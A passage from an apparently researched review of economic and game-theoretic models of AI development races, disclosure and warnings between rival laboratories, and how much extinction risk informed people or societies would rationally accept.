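*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

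A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, a number that measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowered its safety level by 0.02 would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. But it would also add two percentage points of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

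When each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team knows it will probably lose if it is careful, so it takes risks. In equilibrium, when neither team can do better by changing its choice, each sets its safety level at half its capability, and the overall chance of disaster is 33%.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the chance of disaster rises to 42%. The weaker team gains nothing if its rival wins, so it would drop every precaution if that could win the race. To stay ahead, the stronger team must keep its safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

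The race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about one another, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Adding competitors usually increases the danger too. With five teams instead of two, the three probabilities become 60%, 67% and 67%.

Enmity can represent how terrible a disaster would be, since the model has no separate setting for this. If a team gains *V* from winning safely, gains nothing if its rival wins safely, and loses *D* in a disaster, its enmity on the model's scale from 0 to 1 is *V*/(*V* + *D*). The table applies the model's formulas to two teams with a µ of 2.

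| What both teams believe | *V* | *D* | Enmity | Disaster risk, own capability known | Disaster risk, both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 19% | 23% |
| Disaster is three times as bad | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 13% | 12% |
| Winning is worth three times as much | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 26% | 33% |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 19% | 23% |

Teams become more careful if they learn only that the danger is greater, and less careful if they learn only that the prize is larger. If they learn that both are greater in the same proportion, they behave exactly as before. Both teams could therefore become three times as afraid of disaster without slowing down, if they also learned that the prize was three times as large.

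Learning about the rival raises the risk in three rows of the table. It lowers the risk slightly in the fourth, where teams care much more about avoiding disaster than about beating each other.

### How close the rival is

In this model the better score always wins, however small the margin. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) by Emery, Park and Trager, keeps the two competitors' choices and payoffs the same but lets luck help decide the winner. A setting called decisiveness controls how much a lead matters. At a decisiveness of 6, for example, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

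When two competitors learn each other's capabilities, both can relax if they are far apart, but each has a strong reason to cut corners if they are nearly level. Emery and colleagues find that the added danger in close races outweighs the benefit in uneven ones only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own only when decisiveness is above 6. Complete ignorance, even of one's own capabilities, is never the more dangerous condition, though no real laboratory could choose it.

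They also let the loser's carelessness contribute to the disaster, since a losing team's AI could do harm too. This makes races more dangerous, partly because losers tend to have taken more risks and partly because each side relies on the other's precautions.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another GovAI draft, models a race that unfolds over time. One state starts with more technical knowledge, but the other may catch up. In each period, each state can wait and learn more, or choose a version of the technology to deploy. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. The laggard's behaviour matters most. If it is far behind, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the danger grows only if it catches up. If it hates to lose and is within reach of the leader, it gambles on a version it does not understand,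 and catching up makes it less inclined to gamble.

The same fear can therefore affect the two sides differently, as it does in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides were equally careful, and both sides think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. With a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, the model's formulas imply that the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, while the laggard races.

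In the model of Stafford and colleagues, states that learn the technology is safer than they expected respond by deploying more powerful versions. At some levels of safety, the risk this adds outweighs the improvement in safety. The same mechanism should help warnings reduce risk, because a state that learns a version is more dangerous than it thought has a reason to choose a less powerful one.

Knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has stopped, so these findings don't necessarily count against the inspections discussed in the previous section. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further progress raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational,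 both stop by a definite point because each knows the other will follow. If each firm learns too late that the other has stopped, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

Even this kind of transparency can do harm when firms only moderately trust each other. A firm that isn't sure whether its rival would ever stop may prefer to wait and see, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh find that somewhat better monitoring can eliminate an outcome in which both firms stop early, and that much better monitoring then restores it.

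### When a warning reveals a lead

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) looks at a warning that a rival fully believes. A laboratory finds solid evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. It can publish the evidence, which helps others defend themselves, or keep quiet. A rival laboratory then either keeps to its research schedule or speeds up. Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software.

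In Ding's numerical example, a rival that speeds up gains 10 if the first laboratory has reached an important milestone and nothing otherwise. It also loses 3, plus another 3 if the hazard is real, because hurrying is then riskier. Before any news, the rival sees a 22% chance that the first laboratory has reached the milestone and a 20% chance that the hazard is real. It expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up, so it keeps to its schedule.

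Proof of the hazard raises the expected loss from hurrying. But advanced laboratories are more likely to find such hazards, so the proof also raises the estimated chance of the milestone to 70%. The rival now expects to gain 7 and lose 6 by speeding up, and it has a stronger reason to race than before, even though it accepts everything in the warning.

That calculation assumes that every laboratory with such evidence publishes it. But advanced laboratories have more to lose if a rival chases them, so they publish less often, and the rival takes this into account. When publishing a warning is worth 4 to a laboratory, 18% of the advanced ones with evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The warnings still do slightly more good than harm, because defenders can act on them. When publishing is worth 7, laboratories publish more warnings,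 but the rival speeds up after every one, and accidents become more likely than they would be without any warnings.

Ding does not conclude that laboratories should keep quiet. If a laboratory's only reward for a warning is protection from the shared accident, its warnings reduce the risk on balance, because otherwise it would not send them. Confidential reporting also helps. In the example where publishing is worth 4, adding a private channel to defenders cuts the share of public warnings that the rival responds to from 61% to 8%, and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

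The result depends on the rival being able to catch up. If it could not, news of the leader's progress would discourage it instead. The result also depends on danger increasing with progress, which seems plausible for AI because the abilities that make a system dangerous are often the ones that make it useful.

A warning can also settle doubts about whether superintelligence is possible. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states race more readily when they are confident that someone can build it. For two equal states with a winner-takes-all prize, their formulas imply that doubling the technological uncertainty halves how bad losing control must be for a mutual pause to be stable, from about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good to about 0.8 times. An alarming demonstration that removed the uncertainty would therefore have to make losing control seem much worse just to keep a pause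 as attractive as it was.

### Warnings that rivals do not believe

A laboratory may also suspect that a rival's warning is a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because a safety project slows a laboratory down, each has a motive to frighten its rival into starting one.

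Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that some AI danger is imminent. Its rival would report the danger if it existed, but would also sound a false alarm in half of the cases where it did not. A report then raises the laboratory's estimate only to 18%. If the rival sounded false alarms just 5% of the time, the same report would raise it to 69%. (These figures are an illustration and do not come from the conference paper.)

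In the conference model, laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they act, and even compelling warnings fail to bring joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after systems that stay in one state long after conditions have changed. The model's other main result is that a laboratory that shows only its most alarming evidence, to make a warning seem more severe, can undermine trust in everything it shares.

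A warning is most credible to a rival that is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. A rival that can reproduce a dangerous capability probably has similar technology, so warnings would be most believable between close competitors. But these competitors also have the strongest reasons to cut corners in a decisive race. More distant rivals can more easily dismiss a warning as a manoeuvre.

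An independent body that tested systems and reported only the danger might avoid both problems. It would have less reason than a competitor to exaggerate, and it could leave out much of what a rival would want to know about the leader's progress. But reporting that a dangerous capability exists would still reveal some of that progress, as in Ding's example.

### When the danger drops out of the calculation

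The most pessimistic of these models implies that even a perfect understanding of the danger would not restrain competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people do. The first to deploy takes most or all of the prize, but if its system escapes control, both states suffer equally.

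Suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of a safe deployment is 70%, deployment costs 10, and a catastrophe means a loss of 300 for each state. A state that deploys first expects to gain 70 from the prize, lose 90 from the danger and pay 10 for deployment, so it ends at −30. A state that lets its rival go first gets none of the prize and faces the same danger, so it ends at −90. Deploying first is better by 60, even though the state expects a net loss. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the two results become −120 and −180, but the difference is still 60 because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys first.

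The incentive to go first is stronger if each state thinks itself the more careful. If a state thinks its own deployment would be safe 70% of the time and its rival's only 60%, the advantage of going first is 90 points, and doubling the harm from a catastrophe raises it to 120. The states most afraid of the technology then have the strongest reason to build it before anyone else. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium.

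The algebra is right, but the comparison leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will press on, so a state can only choose between going first and coming second. If neither state deployed, both would get 0, which is better than the −30 from going first. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the state that would have gone first gains 120 points from a joint decision not to deploy, up from 30. A greater danger therefore gives both states more reason to want a deal, but no more reason to hold back without one. This fits the previous section's result that fear widens the bargaining range.

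In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that, above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect to be worse off if they reach AGI.

If a disaster harmed only the developer who took the risk, enough danger would make even competitors acting alone careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this case. Developers in the model can work safely or unsafely, and they tend to copy whichever approach has been more successful. Unsafe work is faster and cheaper, but a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's own gains.

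Han and colleagues' formulas imply that if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, developers as a group do best by taking the risk when the chance of disaster is below 33%, and by working safely above that. But safe work only spreads once the chance exceeds 78%. If the chance rose from 20% to 70%, working safely would become better for the group, but the developers would keep taking the risk. Han and colleagues find that voluntary pledges, with penalties for breaking them, make safe behaviour much more common when the chance is between 33% and 78%.

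### The case that understanding stops the race

Katzke and Futerman argue that governments that understand superintelligence well enough to race for it also understand it well enough to stop. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by people who call for a race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, know this, and put their own survival first. They draw three consequences from these assumptions.

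The first is a higher risk of war. A system that could defeat a nuclear power's deterrent would threaten that power's survival, so the nuclear power might attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike. A rival that didn't see what was at stake would have no such motive, but then there would be no need to race against it. Data centres on the required scale would also be hard to hide. A rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

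Racing also makes a loss of control more likely. To give its owner a decisive advantage, a superintelligence must outclass every other AI system and every foreign army at the time, so it could also overwhelm its owner's army. Reaching that level probably requires a very fast jump in ability, which leaves little time to develop and test methods of control.

The last danger remains even if the system obeys. The few people who controlled it would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

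If all this is right, the race is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives this view some support with a more elaborate model. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while knowledge of how to make it safe advances at a steady rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, the greater the danger to both. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At medium levels, both are equilibria. At high levels, only restraint is, even with no government to enforce it. Greater danger encourages restraint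 in this model, but not in Tan's, because here a leader that pauses makes everyone safer. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends mainly on the assumption that states put survival first. If survival were all that mattered, a state whose rival was certain to hold back would gain nothing by building superintelligence, so even a small danger would be reason enough not to build it. They therefore write that a "non-negligible" probability of disaster is sufficient. But governments also want the technology's benefits, so the likelihood of disaster matters, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control would be. In the opening section's game, the states were still in a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe was 30%, which is far from negligible.

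A state that cares only about survival would also consider how long its rival's restraint will last. In the opening section's example from Katzke and Futerman, restraint under a treaty is safer for the United States only if the treaty lowers the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10%, the chance of losing control of an American one. If Washington thought China had about a 14% chance of eventually breaking the treaty and winning the race, it would still build. Greater fear of losing control would help to solve this commitment problem by raising the 10% estimate.

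The other dangers are also less certain to restrain a government. A concentration of power would be a disaster for citizens, but it might appeal to the leaders who would hold that power. The threat of attack weakens if the laggard thinks it can still win, and a Chinese company might well think so if it is about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated. In that case the danger of losing control is greater, as Katzke and Futerman point out, but governments find that danger the easiest to doubt.

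Finally, the argument applies only to governments that have decided to race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman observed in 2024 that the dominant American aim was a general technological lead over China. A country pursuing that aim could get close to superintelligence, one profitable system at a time, without its leaders ever holding the beliefs that are supposed to stop them.

Still, their argument is a strong reply to anyone who claims both that superintelligence would decide the fate of nations and that racing for it is prudent. It is weaker as a prediction that governments will stop racing once they understand the dangers, because a government could accept every danger on the list and still judge that the prize, or the risk of a rival breaking its promise, outweighs them.

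### How large the effects might be

All of these models show only that an outcome is possible. Ding's example refutes the claim that a true and credible warning must slow a race, and Fudenberg and Koh refute the claim that competitors can never restrain themselves without a government. Neither result indicates how often these outcomes occur.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In a model with three laboratories, racing takes them through the takeoff, the period of rapid progress towards much more powerful AI, in 18 months. With a common rule on the share of resources going to research, it would take 69 months. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and the comparison shows little about what happens when competitors learn something new.

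Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could then get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that openness usually makes a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because openness in Gan's model means sharing discoveries, which removes a lead, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model it means revealing capabilities, which only shows who is ahead. Even so, modellers' advice on whether AI companies should be more open would depend on which model they used.

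Nobody has measured enmity between laboratories or how decisive a small lead in AI would be. The direction of several effects depends on those quantities. In the table above, the same disclosure raises the risk of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and lowers it when enmity is 0.25. Ding suggests studying what warnings do in practice by comparing the dates of a rival's actions with the schedule it had before the warning, and by separating a rush for new capabilities from purely defensive measures. That would require records that competing companies usually keep secret.

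## How much risk an informed person would accept

The results of race models depend on how good they assume a safe win would be and how bad they assume a disaster would be. Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate these values from how much people benefit from money and longer life. Their work gives a rough idea of the most risk someone would accept if they understood the danger and had no rival to worry about.

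Suppose a person values death at 0, the life they can expect without advanced AI at *V*₀, and the life they would have with safe AI at *V*₁. If the AI has a probability *p* of killing everyone, building it has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*V*₁. This is more than *V*₀ when *p* is below the person's risk cut-off, 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁.

Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years and believes that safe AI would extend this to 80 without changing anything else. If every year counts equally, the highest risk of death from AI this person would accept is 1 − 40/80, or 50%. Going ahead would give them an expected 56 years at a 30% risk, but only 32 at a 60% risk.

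Doubt about the benefit lowers the cut-off a great deal. If safe AI has only a one-in-ten chance of providing the extra 40 years, the person can expect 44 years with it, and the cut-off drops to 9%. Later years may also count for less than earlier ones. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death for that doubling values the second 40 years at a ninth of the first 40, which is not irrational.

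### Gambling on growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who gives everyone's welfare equal weight and must decide how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. (Jones made up the 1% for illustration.)

A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so Jones values a year of life at about six years of consumption. Another year of AI offers a 10% gain for a 1% risk, which is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. Six is below that threshold, so the planner switches the AI on. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and when it eventually passes ten, the planner switches the AI off.

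How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure it with a coefficient, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

With γ at 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the planner runs it for four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the chance of extinction is 4%. If the annual risk of extinction doubles to 2%, the planner never starts the AI at either value of γ.

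Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts the AI, so it directly gives cut-offs for acceptable risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, an extreme case that Jones calls a singularity. AI may also double life expectancy to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
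|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

### Why longer life counts for more than wealth

Even infinite wealth is worth a risk of only about 7%, because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, a year at today's average American consumption scores 6 on Jones's scale, a year at double that consumption scores 6.5, and no amount of consumption can bring the score above 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 for ever, the basic formula would give a cut-off of 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would gradually deliver much of the same gain without the danger, which halves the cut-off to about 7%.

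When γ is exactly 1, well-being has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics focuses on values above 1. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop AI that could take over all human work if nobody can remove the danger of extinction. This result fails only if well-being has no ceiling.

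The ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life, because a second century can be as good as the first. In Jones's model, doubling life expectancy would by itself justify a risk of 25%. If the planner did not discount later years, it would justify a risk of 50%, as in the example of 40 and 80 years.

Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% extinction risk falls between the two sets of cut-offs for the higher values of γ. At that risk, an informed public that expected only prosperity from superintelligence should refuse it, while one that also expected to live twice as long might go ahead. Whether informed people would accept large risks therefore depends mainly on whether they believe AI will greatly extend life, and leaders who doubt this have much less reason to accept the danger.

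Jones also notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. With γ at 2, under the formula for infinite consumption, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a cut-off of 14% instead of 7%. Two governments that agreed about the risk could therefore disagree about whether to take it, simply because one country is richer.

### Paying to reduce a risk one accepts

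People who accept a risk may still pay a lot to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much would be worth spending to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP when people cut back activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

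In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1%, and safety spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people now alive. If society also gives modest weight to future generations, the best share rises to 29.5%.

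Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending on reducing AI risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of cases. It was zero in a third of cases, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk.

Still, the two papers are compatible. Someone with a cut-off of 5% would go ahead at a risk of 1% and also want society to spend heavily on reducing it. Informed acceptance can explain why a government refuses to pause, but it does not easily explain why one would neglect shared safety research or testing, unless it thinks they would achieve nothing. Another explanation, which Jones suggests, is that the AI laboratories' actions have "huge externalities".

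### Launching now or later

Bostrom considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette. If everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country, people would live about 1,400 years. They can now expect another 40 on average, so by the basic formula, building superintelligence would raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, that threshold would be 33%.

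These figures apply to a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while researchers make the technology safer, but about 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk every year. When the risk is 50%, a year's delay lowers it by 5 percentage points, which easily justifies the deaths. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year's delay lowers it by only 1.9 points. About the same share of people would die during that year but would have survived a launch, so there is no longer any reason to wait.

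In the table below, the middle column follows from Bostrom's formula for the best launch date, and the last column gives results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk below which it is best to launch at once | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
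| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The option of waiting greatly lowers the risk a person should accept. Someone who would accept a 97% risk if the only alternative were never to launch should refuse a 4% risk if researchers can halve the danger every year. Jones also says that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that the cut-offs in *The A.I. Dilemma* would apply only then. In a post, Houlden (2024) adds the option of a pause to Jones's model. According to a 2025 correction, the original code missed some cases in which a pause was optimal.

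Bostrom's other assumptions mostly change the length of the delay. With an initial risk of 20% and research that removes 10% of it a year, the best delay is eight months. If people also discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay becomes 2.6 years. If they also expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good, they should launch at once, but a little risk aversion brings back a delay of about a year.

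Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after someone has built artificial general intelligence, because researchers could then study the actual system. He therefore suggests reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

Medical progress could also change this conclusion. If people became confident that other research would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could reasonably wait decades for safer AI. Bostrom thinks weaker AI systems might make such a breakthrough, but doubts that they would reduce death rates quickly, because treatments need long trials.

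People of different ages should also want different launch dates. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, then under Bostrom's formula someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%, while someone with 10 years left should launch once it falls to 48%. The sick and the poor likewise have less to lose. Old people may prefer a later date for their grandchildren's sake, though Bostrom replies that the young also have parents and grandparents they would like to save.

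### One person's gain and everyone's risk

A cut-off for society is a poor guide to what individuals will do, because of the externality that AI Impacts describes. The basic formula can show how large the externality's effect might be.

Imagine 1,000 people who each have 40 years left. Each can do something with AI that is worth a week of extra life to them but adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction. They all understand the danger, but the added risk shortens their own expected life by only about a day and a half, so going ahead is sensible from a selfish point of view, and each of them does. Together they raise the risk to almost 10%, and each loses nearly four years of expected life in return for the week.

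A single powerful person can have the same effect if most of the benefits go to them. Suppose the head of an AI company also has 40 years left, and values the wealth and fame of building the first superintelligence as much as two more years of life. The executive would accept a risk of up to 4.8%. If everyone else would gain only the equivalent of one month from having the system now instead of a safer one later, they would accept at most 0.2%. At a risk of 1%, the executive would therefore want to launch while everyone else would want to wait.

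Counting future generations, who have no vote, would lower the social cut-off further. In Jones's example, modest concern for future people triples the value at stake in an extinction. If the benefit of launching early stayed at one month for each living person, this would lower everyone else's cut-off from 0.2% to 0.07%.

Private and social cut-offs also differ on when to launch AI. People who care only about themselves compare the danger from AI with their own chance of dying from any cause. Humanity survives the deaths of individuals, so someone who cared only about its survival would compare the danger from AI with other threats of extinction. If those threats came to 0.1% a year, safe AI would remove them, and research removed 10% of the danger from AI each year, the same reasoning would recommend launching at a risk of about 1%, not 19%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder,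 2021) finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a technique that lowered the risk from 30% to 15% could lead a selfish developer with a cut-off of 20% to launch when they would otherwise have held back.

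### Objections to accepting the risk

Bostrom's most controversial choice is to leave future people out of the calculation. In 2003, he argued that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely. In Jones's model, if AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen life, the highest risk the planner would accept falls towards zero as the planner discounts the future less and less.

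But concern for the future can also justify accepting more risk, because future people would benefit from longer lives too. When Jones gives the future more weight and AI doubles life expectancy, the cut-off for infinite consumption with γ at 2 rises from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure depends on the birth rate staying the same while fewer people die, so that the population grows faster for ever. If the number of births each year is fixed instead and people live twice as long, Jones's cut-off is 50%.

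Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on the huge number of possible future people, because that argument implies that governments should reduce the risk of extinction even at extreme cost to the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

People may have a lower cut-off even if they don't count trillions of future lives, because they may also care about their children or humanity's survival. Suppose that, for the person who could live 40 or 80 years, the end of humanity would add a loss as bad as their own death. Extinction then scores −40 instead of 0, and the cut-off falls from 50% to 33%. If the added loss is nine times as bad as their own death, the cut-off is 9%.

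In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that AI companies have not asked for the consent of the eight billion people their products might kill. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. By the basic formula, a person with 40 years left should accept a risk of only about one in four million to save five minutes. Bostrom's patient accepts a far higher risk because the benefit is much greater. But the taxi driver and the surgeon both ask the people at risk first, which AI companies have not done.

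Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, since a single person could veto the technology. Häggström therefore calls for collective consent through elections in which voters understand AI risk and candidates treat it as a central issue. *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom, asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

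Delay also imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it. A dying patient may lose their only chance of a cure if the majority votes to delay superintelligence. But the two risks are not equal, because a majority can later reverse a delay, while extinction is permanent. The objection about consent seems ethically strong, but it does much less to show that companies or governments will stop, since they can act without anyone's consent unless a law prevents them.

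Häggström also warns against applying a risk cut-off to each AI model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% risk of extinction would be acceptable, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. If developers accepted a 2% risk with every new release, extinction would become more likely than not after 35 releases.

The valuations are the weakest part of these calculations. Nobody has ever lived for 1,400 years, and a theory that counts every year equally gives such a life enormous weight. If safe AI had only a 1% chance of leading to 1,400-year lives, and people otherwise lived another 40 years as before, the formula would still give a cut-off of 25%. Bostrom tests the assumption that every year counts equally by making later years count for less, using a figure from health economics. This lowers the cut-off for a doubled lifespan from 50% to about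 40%, but the cut-off for 1,400 years is still about 93%.

Estimates of the value of life have a similar limitation. Economists base them largely on how people handle small risks, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs, and people may feel differently about a one-in-four chance of dying. Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. As Jones acknowledges, many people feel that the risk of extinction is worse, and giving it more weight would lower the cut-offs.

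Häggström guesses that ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. Surveys can test guesses like this, but people who find the offer absurd when they are healthy may reconsider when they are ill. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that old people highly value more life, but it might equally mean that they would be reluctant to gamble with the time they have.

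### When a rival would run the risk anyway

A person may take a risk far above their own cut-off if they believe someone else will take it anyway. Suppose two leaders each believe that their project has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and that if they don't finish first, a rival will finish a similar project with a 25% chance. The benefits would be the same whoever succeeded. Both leaders value life without AI at 40 points. The reluctant leader values life with safe AI at 44.4 points, which gives a cut-off of 10%, and the eager leader values it at 80, which gives a cut-off of 50%.

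| | Build first | Let the rival build | Enforceable treaty under which nobody builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant leader | 35.6 | 33.3 | 40 |
| Eager leader | 64 | 60 | 40 |

Both leaders build, and both can truthfully say that the technology is dangerous and that a rival would otherwise build a worse version. But only the eager leader has accepted the risk outright and would turn down the treaty. The reluctant leader would sign it and, like the United States in Katzke and Futerman's example, keeps building because of bargaining failure.

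A leader's motives can also change during a project. Fear of a German atomic bomb did much to start the Manhattan Project, but its physicists tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. Some of them had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As Häggström recounts, three physicists concluded that this was very unlikely, but they wrote in their report that further work on the question was "highly desirable". The war with Japan still put pressure on the United States to accept the risk, but the German threat that had first seemed to justify the bomb was gone.

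Even people who accept the risk outright may want some agreements. In Bostrom's model, if the starting risk is 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the average person can expect 700 more years of life if someone launches a superintelligence immediately and 909 if everyone waits ten years. Waiting 30 years gives 668, slightly worse than launching immediately, and a permanent ban gives 40. These people should therefore welcome a ten-year pause. But if they expect it to take more than about 30 years to prove superintelligence safe, they should oppose a ban that lasts until then.

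They would also have to believe that the pause would end. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, including by driving research into secret military programmes or by turning into a permanent ban. In the example, a ten-year pause is worth accepting only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 24%. People who want superintelligence eventually may refuse a pause because nobody can credibly promise to lift it. This differs from the usual commitment problem in arms control, where each side worries that the other will break the agreement too soon.

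## Experiments and war games with groups that face a known danger

A group may fail to get protection even when the risk is above the cut-off at which each member should want it. Experimenters have studied this by giving groups real money, telling them how likely they are to lose it and letting them pay to prevent the loss. Most had climate change in mind, but the rules fit many shared dangers.

### Paying to prevent a likely loss

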